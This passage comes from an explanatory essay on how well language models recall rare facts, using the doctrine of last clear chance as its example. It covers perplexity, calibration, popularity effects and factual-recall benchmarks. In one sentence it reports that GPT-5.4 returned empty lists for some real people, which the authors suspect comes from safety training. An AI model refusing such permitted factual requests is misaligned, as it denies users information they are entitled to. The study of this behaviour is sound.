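Of 100 such doctrines, about 44 would be missing from the results, and it would take about 30,000 lists to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing any given one. Hong and You's evenly spaced codes reduce the chance of missing a doctrine to about 18 per cent if all of its probability lies in one stretch of the code range. If the doctrine can follow many different concepts, its probability is scattered over many stretches, and the chance of missing it is closer to 44 per cent.

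A doctrine's absence from a model's lists is stronger evidence of ignorance if a model that knew the doctrine would list it often. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the model doesn't know the doctrine, and that a model without the knowledge would never name it. If a model that knew the doctrine would include it in 1 list in 10,000, its absence from 8,192 lists raises the probability of ignorance to 69 per cent. If the rate were 1 list in 100,000, the probability would rise only to 52 per cent. Absence is strong evidence only for concepts that a knowledgeable model would list often, such as negligence. If negligence never appeared in 8,192 lists of legal concepts, there would be a problem with the model or its settings.

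Changing the prompt can bring out much of what short lists omit. The method in *Verbalized Sampling* asks a model for several answers together with their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers works about as well. On a set of simple questions with many correct answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave 6 per cent of the correct answers when limited to one answer, 48 per cent with up to ten, and 92 per cent with up to 100. A single answer can't cover more than one item, so the 6 per cent reflects the limit on length and isn't evidence of ignorance. Hong and You's 16-token lists impose a similar limit.

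Even a long list tests only whether a model produces a name unprompted. To find out whether a model knows the doctrine of last clear chance, one has to name it and ask about it, for example by describing an accident and asking whether the careless victim can recover damages.

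## Does a confident explanation mean a correct one?

A model asked to explain the doctrine of last clear chance will nearly always produce fluent text. Short factual answers are more likely to be correct when the model assigns their tokens higher probabilities. This link is weaker for a whole explanation, in which few tokens state a fact, and it can disappear when the model has learned a strong but misleading association.

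### Routine words outweigh the facts

Take an explanation of 100 tokens, of which 97 are routine wording and three state facts, such as a year, a court and the winning party. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If the model is guessing at the facts and gives those three tokens a probability of 0.05 each, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{97\ln 0.9+3\ln 0.05}{100}\right)=1.21$$

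On the three factual tokens alone, perplexity would have risen from 1.11 to 20. The overall perplexity would reach the same 1.21 without any guesses if the factual tokens stayed at a probability of 0.9 and a slight change of style lowered each routine token to 0.823. A reader who sees only that figure can't tell an explanation with three guesses from a well-informed one in less formulaic prose.

Form also affects the perplexity of computer code. Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025), in *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, measured the perplexity of 2,254 files of published code with a range of models. Shell scripts consistently had high perplexity and Java files low perplexity, but this difference doesn't show that Java programs have fewer bugs.

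Scoring only the factual tokens would remove the dilution but would not help with confident errors. If the model gives a wrong year a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is still 1.11.

### What perplexity leaves out

The proof by Veličković and colleagues shows an extreme case of dilution. Suppose a model reliably copies a string of a million zeros, and someone changes the last 0 to a 1. For the type of model they study, changing one symbol in a very long input barely changes the output probabilities, so the model still writes a million zeros and gets only the last digit wrong. The penalty for that error has an upper limit, so it becomes negligible when averaged over a million tokens. A test on Google's Gemma 3 4B broadly matched the theory, with some noise. As the strings grew longer, the perplexities of the two strings converged, and the probability of copying the final 1 correctly fell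 sharply.

Legal explanations are much shorter than this, and the proof establishes only that such failures exist. A second argument in the paper applies at any length. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, always gives its chosen answer the probability $c$, and is right in a share $a$ of cases. Scored on the correct answers, its perplexity is

$$\exp\bigl(-a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c)\bigr)$$

A model that is right 70 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.7 has a perplexity of 1.84. One that is right 80 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a perplexity of 2.53, so the more accurate model gets the worse score. At the same confidence, it would have to be right about 87 per cent of the time to match the first model's perplexity.

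Self-scored perplexity uses the model's confidence in the answer it chose, rather than the probability it gave the correct answer. If that confidence is $c$, the perplexity is $1/c$, which does not depend on accuracy. A model with a confidence of 0.99 has a perplexity of 1.01 whether it is right 80 per cent of the time or 50. Self-scored perplexity can indicate correctness only if $c$ varies from question to question and is higher where the model is more often right.

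A link between confidence and accuracy on familiar material need not hold on unfamiliar material. Veličković and colleagues trained a small model to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On strings no longer than those in training, copies with lower perplexity were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between perplexity and accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, eight times the longest in training, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. This test used unusually long strings, which are not the same as rare doctrines.

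### Popular subjects and confident errors

*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) measures how accuracy and confidence vary with popularity. It uses three sets of questions built from Wikidata: 10,964 on who directed a film, 2,157 on who performed a song, and 13,309 on the city where a basketball player was born. It measures confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer. Because the answers are only names, few other tokens dilute the average.

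| Model | Films: correct / confidence | Songs: correct / confidence | Players: correct / confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72% / 0.90 | 36% / 0.79 | 13% / 0.60 |
| Qwen2-7B | 40% / 0.82 | 26% / 0.78 | 10% / 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% / 0.75 | 12% / 0.79 | 4% / 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47% / 0.88 | 25% / 0.87 | 7% / 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 44% / 0.88 | 19% / 0.84 | 8% / 0.80 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 94% / 0.99 | 72% / 0.95 | 35% / 0.79 |

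Every model is overconfident on every set. Llama's confidence falls with its accuracy, but Qwen2.5-7B is slightly more confident on players, where it is right 4 per cent of the time, than on films, where it is right 21 per cent of the time. These are all older models, and current ones would probably get more answers right.

Ni and colleagues measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on the subject or the answer. They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both. Accuracy rose with the number of articles that mention both the subject and the correct answer. With the other measures held constant, the rank correlations were 0.08 to 0.35 for films and 0.21 to 0.39 for songs. Accuracy also rose with a film's popularity, but the director's popularity made almost no difference.

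Models tended to be more confident when their answer co-occurred more often with the subject, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.60 for films and 0.36 to 0.61 for songs. Correct answers partly explain this, because they tend to have both high co-occurrence and high confidence. But among wrong answers alone, the correlations were still 0.18 to 0.50 for films and 0.14 to 0.66 for songs. Models thus tend to be more confident in a wrong director if Wikipedia often mentions that person alongside the film, perhaps as its producer. The pattern was as strong in the larger Qwen2.5 models as in the smaller one. For basketball players, the correlation among wrong answers was close to zero, possibly because so few articles mention a player and a city together.

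The paper also argues that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the right ones, or to co-occur more with the subject, but the evidence is uneven. For films and songs, 44 to 64 per cent of the open models' wrong answers were more popular than the correct answer, and we would expect about half if popularity played no part. The directors that ChatGPT wrongly named had pages in a median of 5 language editions, compared with 21 for the correct ones. The evidence is much stronger for birthplaces, where 69 to 79 per cent of the open models' wrong cities were more popular than the right one. ChatGPT's wrong cities had pages in a median of 186 editions, compared with 75 for the correct ones, and it named the same cities repeatedly.

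### Correcting confidence for popularity

To correct the models' confidence, Ni and colleagues trained a small neural network for each model and question set, using half of the questions. The network estimates the chance that an answer is right, based on its token probability and the popularity measures. On the other half of the questions, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254. The calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers, fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

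Popularity contributed little to that second improvement. The same network given only the token probability reached a calibration error of 0.052, and a standard statistical method that also ignores popularity reached 0.038. Anyone with a set of answers marked right or wrong can learn that a score of 0.8 from a particular model means a 20 per cent chance of being right.

Popularity did improve the separation of right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 meaning chance. Adding the co-occurrence count raised AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877. For films and songs, co-occurrence alone correctly classified about 87 per cent of answers as right or wrong, compared with 81 or 82 per cent for token probability.

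This correction is close to looking the answer up. A film's Wikipedia article normally names its director, so a correct answer will share at least one article with the film. In the five open models, the median correct director shared 11 to 24 articles with the film, while the median wrong one shared none or one. The correction will therefore help least where the reference collection contains little relevant information, as with the birthplaces. When the models estimated the popularity measures themselves, the share of answers sorted correctly rose only from 77 to 79 per cent, compared with 84 per cent when the real counts were used.

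### Errors that follow the route of correct recall

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) looked inside Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to find out why some errors look like knowledge. They built on earlier work that describes recall in three steps. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model's early layers gather what it has learned about Obama, the middle layers pass this information to the last word of the prompt, and the final layers extract a city from it.

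The same steps can produce "Chicago", because so much text links Obama to that city. A model that has learned nothing about an obscure person has no such information to pass along, and fills in a plausible city from the wording of the question. Cheang and colleagues call the first kind of error an associated hallucination and the second an unassociated one. (Their own example of a correct association, that Obama studied in Chicago, is an error of the first kind. He taught there, but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.)

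They sorted the errors by stopping the later words of the prompt from drawing on the subject's name and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Of Llama's 12,293 answers, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors. These proportions depended heavily on the subject's page views.

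| Subject's popularity | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Popular subjects produce fewer errors overall, but associated errors make up about 29 per cent of errors in the most popular group and about 1 per cent in the least popular.

Token probability could distinguish correct answers from unassociated errors, but not from associated ones. AUROC was 0.86 in Llama and 0.89 in Mistral for unassociated errors, but 0.49 and 0.46 for associated errors, which is no better than chance. Classifiers trained on the models' internal numbers did a little better on associated errors, at 0.57 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that these signals mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored associations, not whether the result is true.

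The sorting rule may exaggerate the contrast. Blocking the subject's name can change the output more when the model had put nearly all its probability on one answer, so the rule probably selects confident errors. Its threshold is also the average for correct answers, which many correct answers fall below. Some independent evidence does support the similarity to recall, since disturbing the internal numbers at other points in the model affected associated errors and correct answers in much the same way. The near-chance AUROC is best read as a result about the errors this rule selects, which were 16 per cent of Llama's mistakes.

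### When a common association displaces a rarer one

In the Obama example, the model may well have stored "Honolulu" too. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) study such cases, in which a frequent association suppresses a rarer one that shares most of its wording. When they asked a Qwen model for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, "machine learning" outweighed "African" and the model named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian.

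A model could get a legal question wrong in the same way. Suppose a user describes a careless pedestrian, mentions in passing that the driver had time to stop, and asks whether the pedestrian can recover damages under the old common law. Most of the question resembles text about contributory negligence, where the answer is no, and only the few words about the driver point to last clear chance, a doctrine that could still allow the pedestrian to recover.

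To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained models on artificial statements in pairs of groups. In one set of examples, five different events all had the location "Dubai" and a sixth had "Istanbul". Their measure, $R$, is the probability of the common answer where it is wrong, divided by its probability where it is right. At $R=1$ the model would be exactly as confident in "Dubai" for the sixth event as for the other five, so its confidence would be no guide at all. They found that

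$$R=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

where $P$ is the number of common statements per rare one, and $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the data. Every multiplication of $P$ by the same factor adds the same amount to $R$, so going from 2:1 to 10:1 adds as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1.

The rate also rose logarithmically with the size of the model and with the length of the prompt relative to the words that set the rare case apart. For instance, GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box no chance of being alive when the question was short, but wrongly gave it a 50 per cent chance when the description was longer. Curves fitted to the artificial data predicted the rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences with an average error of 8 per cent.

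The formula can't hold indefinitely, because a logarithm has no upper limit and a probability can't exceed 1. The training data were also tiny and very regular, with 11,800 samples in the artificial set. The events in the Dubai example give no reason to expect Dubai, so in that case the model has mostly learned the usual answer. The result for model size, in particular, may therefore not carry over to large models trained on trillions of tokens, which have seen many more rare facts.

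Some evidence suggests that the rarer fact is often present in the model but outweighed by more common ones. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's output probabilities with and without the words that set the rare case apart, and used the difference to favour answers that depended on those words. On questions about when events took place, this raised Llama-2-7B's score from 41 to 65 per cent without further training.

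If overshadowing works this way in real training text, how well a model explains a doctrine depends on how often that doctrine appears relative to related ones. Last clear chance could appear thousands of times, and the model could still describe contributory negligence instead. The more often contributory negligence appears, the more confident the model would be in that wrong answer.

### When token probability does predict correctness

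Token probability can help distinguish right answers from wrong ones even when a model makes confident errors. In the data of Ni and colleagues, the uncorrected probability of an answer had an average AUROC of 0.839, though the models were severely overconfident. This means that in about 84 of 100 random pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one had the higher probability.

Multiple-choice tests give similar results. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models from 2023 and 2024 on five sets of questions and recorded the probability each model gave to the letter it chose. Most were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. But AUROC rose with accuracy (the correlation across models was 0.83). Falcon 7B got 29 per cent of the questions right and had an AUROC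 of 0.52, while GPT-4 Turbo got 87 per cent right and had an AUROC of 0.86.

Both findings can be true. In the paper's example, a model that always gives right answers a probability of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.8 is badly calibrated, but its confidence separates the two perfectly. Plaut and colleagues found that 20 marked questions were enough to choose a cut-off below which a model should decline to answer, and that declining improved its score when wrong answers carried a penalty. However, the token scores in Kim and Kang's experiment changed a lot with the preceding text, so a cut-off chosen for one prompt may not suit another.

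A model's accuracy is only a rough guide to how informative its probabilities are. Mixtral 8x7B answered 69 per cent of the questions correctly, more than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.76 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Multiple-choice questions are also an unusually favourable case, because the prompt contains the correct answer and the model can give its choice in a single token. For longer outputs, Kotti and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sharma and others in which computer code written with higher entropy was less often correct. Code has stricter rules than legal prose, so the link may be weaker for explanations of legal doctrines.

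### What post-training does to calibration

Base models are often well calibrated on factual questions, if confidence means agreement between repeated answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers per question, used another model to group those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the confidence. They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, on ordinary trivia and on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard. Small models were as well calibrated as large ones because, although they knew fewer answers, their repeated answers also agreed less, which lowered their confidence.

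The likely reason is the training loss, which is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often each answer actually occurs, as with the names in a list of legal concepts. If a model puts a probability of 0.7 on answers that turn out to be right 60 per cent of the time, lowering that probability is an easy way to reduce the loss, and long training should do so. Nakkiran and colleagues prove part of this argument and leave part as a conjecture. The argument requires the model to have a good estimate of how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first word. The model usually has no such estimate for mathematics problems with written reasoning, and it was poorly calibrated on them.

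Post-training often removes this calibration, and many of the fine-tuned models were overconfident. Of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the one that also had preference tuning was much worse. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as the original training and preference tuning does not.

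The sharpening formula from preference tuning may explain why such models can still rank their answers well. Suppose a base model gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and such answers are right 80 and 60 per cent of the time. If each answer has only one alternative, and raters can't tell which is correct, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them gives 0.94 and 0.69. Both are now too high, but the answer more likely to be right still has the higher probability. Real tuning is messier, so the ranking may not always hold.

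Developers can also train models directly for calibration. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a method with two separate rewards, one for correct answers and one for how well agreement between sampled answers tracks correctness.

A model can also be well calibrated over a whole set of questions while being underconfident on some and overconfident on others. If its confidence is 0.7 on every question, and it is right on 90 per cent of the common ones and 50 per cent of an equal number of rare ones, it is perfectly calibrated overall. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their result to fail on questions designed around popular misconceptions, where the training text favours the wrong answer.

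### Stated confidence in newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are at least two years old. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) is a case study of newer models' stated confidence on a very different task. Lee gave six models three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer. The models also rated their confidence in each match from 0 to 100.

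| Model | Mean stated confidence | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 68 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62 | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 85 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88 | +0.02 |

Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, and the difference was small. Without any information about where the texts came from, it matched 94 per cent of them correctly with an average confidence of 67, while DeepSeek V4 matched 23 per cent correctly with an average confidence of 88.

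All the results come from repeated runs on the same three texts, which Lee used because they go against stereotype. We can't use them to estimate how stated confidence behaves on legal doctrines, where a model can draw on learned facts instead of impressions of style. The ratings also vary little, especially DeepSeek's, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

On the texts without background information, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 64 and its accuracy was 63 per cent, whereas GPT-4o's confidence had exceeded its accuracy by 60 points. Yet across all the matching tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence in a particular match was practically unrelated to whether that match was right.

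## How accurate are models on rare facts?

A model's accuracy on rare facts depends partly on whether the user or the model chooses the facts. A model asked for the year of *Davies v. Mann* has to give a year or decline to answer, but it can leave the year out if asked for everything it knows about last clear chance. In tests that ask for specific facts, accuracy usually falls as subjects become more obscure. It can fall much less when the model chooses which facts to state.

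Precision is the share of a model's statements that are correct, and recall is the share of the facts in a reference list that the model states. Suppose the list contains 40 facts about last clear chance, and a model makes ten statements, eight of which match facts on the list. Its precision is 80 per cent and its recall is 20 per cent. Declining to answer (abstention) can raise precision but not recall.

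### Early tests with pointed questions

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata. They measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views and found that models were more accurate on more popular subjects. Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters got about 15 per cent right, and a much larger version of GPT-3 got about 19 per cent.

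*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sorted its subjects into head, torso and tail, from most to least popular. GPT-4's accuracy fell from about 40 per cent on the head to 33 on the torso and 19 on the tail. This decline fits what Kandpal and colleagues found by counting training documents. In law, Badhe and colleagues cite studies in which models do well on bar exam questions but invent answers about local statutes and rarely cited cases.

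Newer models recall far more facts, and they differ widely in how often they decline to answer. A model with 60 per cent accuracy could answer the other 40 per cent of questions wrongly or decline nearly all of them, so accuracy alone is no longer a good measure of reliability.

### Asking for everything a model knows

Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, let the model choose the facts. They drew 10,000 random subjects from Wikipedia and tested 20 models on samples of them, in four steps:

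1. The prompt names a subject and asks for every fact the model knows about it, in three parts, such as "*Davies v. Mann*, year, 1842". It suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones. A model that doesn't know the subject should return an empty list.
2. For each subject, software collects the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. A language model extracts about 110 reference facts per subject from the article and from search-result snippets.
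3. To measure precision, software finds the ten passages most relevant to each of the model's statements. Another language model, Gemma 4, judges whether they support the statement, contradict it or leave it open.
4. To measure recall, Gemma judges whether the model's list supports each reference fact.

Only supported facts count towards either score. Gemma's judgments matched human judgments on 84 per cent of a small sample for precision and 75 per cent for recall. It accepted 91.5 per cent of facts taken from Wikipedia, but only 2.2 per cent when the last part of the fact was replaced with one from a different subject.

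Recall is measured against the pages collected. Twenty web pages contained on average only 41 per cent of the information found in 200 pages, so a recall of 25 per cent doesn't mean that a model knows a quarter of everything written about a subject.

For a separate test of popularity, Giordano and Razniewski divided the subjects into three bands by their number of Wikidata statements and sampled 200 from each. About 62 per cent of all the subjects were in the lowest band and 5 per cent in the highest.

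| Wikidata statements | GPT-5.4 precision | GPT-5.4 recall | DeepSeek V3.2 precision | DeepSeek V3.2 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 75.7% | 24.2% | 51.2% | 26.4% |
| 20 to 49 | 74.5% | 28.5% | 51.0% | 27.7% |
| 50 or more | 79.2% | 38.7% | 63.0% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.4's recall rose by more than half from the lowest popularity band to the highest, while its precision rose by only 3.5 percentage points. Each precision figure comes from 1,000 statements. Even if those statements were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from about 0 to 7 points, so GPT-5.4's precision may not depend on popularity in this range. DeepSeek's precision rose by 12 points, which chance does not easily explain, but all of the rise came between the middle and highest bands.

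In the lowest band, the two models covered about the same share of the reference facts, but DeepSeek made many more unsupported statements. Llama 4 Scout, the third model tested, had a recall of only 6 to 8 per cent in every band and a precision of 51 to 54 per cent.

### How precision can stay level as recall falls

The likely explanation is that GPT-5.4 says less about subjects it knows less about. Suppose a model could make 12 statements about an obscure doctrine that each have an 80 per cent chance of being right, and any number of others with a 20 per cent chance. If it stops after the first 12, its expected precision is 80 per cent. Going on to 30 would raise the expected number of correct statements from 9.6 to 13.2 but lower expected precision to 44 per cent. For *res judicata*, it might have 40 statements with an 80 per cent chance. If it made only the 80 per cent statements about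 each doctrine, its expected precision would be the same for both, but its list for *res judicata* would be much longer.

Other results in *Beyond Questions* support this explanation. When Giordano and Razniewski asked about 100 things that don't exist, such as the "Valdora Strait", GPT-5.4 made 213 statements about 22 of them, while DeepSeek made 1,944 statements about 43 of them. GPT-5.4 also returned empty lists for 32 of 100 real people. Giordano and Razniewski suspect this is a side effect of safety training rather than a sign that the model lacks knowledge.

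Making a model answer more readily also raises its recall and lowers its precision. Claude Opus 4.6 has a setting for how much reasoning it does before answering. It returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects at the low setting and for 15 at the high setting. From the low to the high setting, its recall rose from 17.2 to 30.6 per cent and its precision fell from 85.3 to 76.9 per cent. The training text was the same in both cases, so neither score measures only what the model has stored.

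The evidence about popularity is still indirect because Giordano and Razniewski report empty lists by type of subject, such as people or plants, but not by popularity band. The prompt also suggests shorter lists for less popular subjects, so GPT-5.4 might be less selective if the prompt asked for 50 facts about every subject. In a related test that varied the suggested numbers, GPT-5.4's precision fell from 78 per cent with the smallest range to between 71 and 73 per cent with larger ones, and DeepSeek's fell from 69 per cent to between 49 and 55.

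Precision as measured here also differs slightly from truth. In the main experiment, the ten passages supported 84.4 per cent of GPT-5.4's statements, contradicted 6.7 per cent and left 8.9 per cent open. DeepSeek's figures were 55.1, 14.4 and 30.5 per cent. Some of the open statements may be true but missing from the passages. If this happens more often with obscure subjects, the test underestimates precision in the lowest band.

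These results contradict the belief that models always state rare facts less reliably, at least for GPT-5.4 and subjects of this kind. But even the least popular subjects had a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and ten or more Wikidata statements. A village court's procedural rules would probably have neither, and this test doesn't show that precision would be as high for such subjects.

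Steady precision across a list also does not guarantee accurate answers to specific questions. A user who asks for the year of *Davies v. Mann* may be asking for a fact that the model would have left out of its own list. The model then has to guess or decline, and its accuracy can be lower for less popular subjects, as it was in PopQA. GPT-5.4 can also make serious mistakes in its own lists. In an early run, it said that the architect Bruce Goff designed the Donald L. Conner House and that the house was in Norman, Oklahoma, but the reference contradicted both claims.

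### The right subject with the wrong details

In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) chose the facts in advance but asked for them in a longer answer. Their software picks a random subject from Wikidata and prompts the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three specific details. For Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children.

The software first checks whether the model declined to answer. It then compares the answer with a description of the subject to see whether the model wrote about the right thing. If so, it checks the three details and counts a missing detail as wrong.

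The two checks separate two kinds of ignorance. On average, 55 per cent of attempted answers from the five smallest models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, failed the first check, compared with 13 per cent from the ten commercial models. The error rate for details in the remaining answers fell less, from 52 to 29 per cent. By analogy, a large model would usually recognise last clear chance as a rule about accidents, but it could still get the year or the parties of the leading case wrong.

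The headline accuracy score gives a model one point out of three for declining, so it mixes knowledge with caution. The published rates make it possible to separate them. GPT-5 declined 10.1 per cent of the questions and wrote about the wrong thing in 8.2 per cent of its attempts, and 23.9 per cent of the details it gave in the other answers were wrong or missing. It therefore supplied

$$0.899 \times 0.918 \times 0.761 = 0.63$$

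or 63 per cent of the requested details. The same calculation gives the following results for other models.

| Model | Details correct | Wrong or missing | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63% | 27% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 36% | under 1% |
| Kimi K2 | 53% | 47% | under 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| GPT-5 mini | 33% | 17% | 50% |

GPT-5 and the older GPT-4.1 supplied the same share of details, but GPT-5 did better because it declined some of the questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong. Of the five models, GPT-5 mini gave the fewest wrong details but also the fewest right ones, and about a third of its headline score came from declining.

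All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is a poor guide to current accuracy. Robertson and colleagues also use popularity to adjust for the difficulty of each set of questions, but they don't report accuracy separately for popular and obscure subjects.

### Scores in late 2026

More recent scores come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models answer 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, without search or other tools. Another model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

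The test has three main scores. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions answered correctly. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. This rate is usually much higher than the share of a model's answers that are false, and the two are easy to confuse.

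Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent. Its net score is 46, so it got about 22 per cent of the questions wrong and left 10 per cent unanswered or partly answered. Its hallucination rate is therefore around 69 per cent, but only about 24 per cent of its full answers were wrong.

Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. If $N$ is the net score and $h$ the hallucination rate, both as fractions, its accuracy is

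$$\frac{N+h}{1+h}=\frac{0.54+0.11}{1.11}=0.59$$

Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to the remaining 37 per cent (figures rounded). About 7 per cent of its full answers were wrong. Fable 5.1 thus knows or guesses more of the answers, but a full answer from Gemini 4 Carbon is much more likely to be right.

Another Gemini model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent. It isn't among the top three by net score, which implies that it got at most about 48 per cent right and left roughly half the questions or more without a full answer. A low hallucination rate is possible even with very little knowledge. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate, 1 per cent.

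The leaders listed for version 1.1 do not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, perhaps because the list predates their results. On the previous version, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 and Fable 5.1 a score of 43. Fable 5.1 got 67 per cent of the questions right, so it got about 24 per cent wrong, much as on the new version.

Scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had a net score of 40, and Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed its lead mainly to higher accuracy. The current score of 54 isn't directly comparable to these earlier scores, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy and most models score lower on it.

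A newer model doesn't always have a better balance of right and wrong answers. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

Recent evidence on open models is more limited. In the main experiment of *Beyond Questions*, their precision was below about 73 per cent, while every closed model except Gemini 3 Flash scored above that. Even so, the open model Kimi K2.5 ranked fourth of the 20 models on precision and recall combined, and larger open models generally did better on that measure than smaller ones.

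These scores come from hard questions in specialist fields, which were not sorted by rarity. A question about a famous case can be hard because it asks for a minor detail. The scores therefore measure how much models can recall without search, but not how steeply accuracy falls as facts become rarer.

### Facts that appear once in training

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives a mathematical argument that a certain kind of model cannot avoid some errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to questions and to answers of "I don't know". The argument uses the number of facts that appear exactly once in training, called singletons, to estimate how many never appear.

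Take birthdays, which a model can't work out from a person's name. Suppose the training text contains 100 million true statements of someone's birthday, each drawn independently, and that person $i$ is the subject of any given statement with probability $p_i$. Over $N$ statements, the expected share that concern someone mentioned exactly once is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

The expected probability that a further statement concerns someone never mentioned is

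$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N}$$

The two differ only by a factor of $1-p_i$ in each term, which is almost 1 unless the person is mentioned extremely often. The share of singletons is therefore a good estimate of how often a new question, drawn in the same way, will be about a person missing from the training text. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which biologists also use to estimate how many species a survey has missed.

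If 20 million of the 100 million statements are singletons, about 20 per cent of new questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. With 365 equally likely dates, a guess is right once in 365 times. A model that always gives a date will therefore be wrong on at least about

$$0.20\times\frac{364}{365}=0.199$$

or 19.9 per cent of all the questions, even if it has memorised every birthday in its training text.

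A model won't necessarily get the singletons themselves wrong, and one with perfect memory would get them all right. The singletons show how much is missing from the training data. Real models forget, as Chang and colleagues found, so their error rates can be well above this minimum.

The 2025 paper states the result as a lower limit on the error rate of a base model. With a large amount of training text, it is approximately

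$$\text{error rate}\geq s-\frac{2}{E}-\delta$$

where $s$ is the share of singletons, $E$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. Calibration here means that, overall, the answers to which the model gives a high probability occur about as often as the model predicts. For birthdays, $s$ is 0.20 and $E$ is 364, so a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 19.5 per cent of the time. The small difference from 19.9 comes from simplifications in the proof.

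### When the limit does not apply

The result assumes that the facts have no pattern, that the training statements are true and that questions come from the same distribution as the training text. Many real facts have patterns. In Merullo and colleagues' experiment, for example, star names contain clues to their constellations. The error rate also depends on what people ask about. People who ask mainly about celebrities will see fewer errors than the limit implies, and genealogists will probably see more.

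The limit is also useless when a question has few possible answers. The question of whether last clear chance helps the plaintiff or the defendant has only one wrong answer, so $2/E$ is 2 and the limit is below zero. The argument is much more relevant to the year of a case or the name of a judge than to the basic rule of a doctrine.

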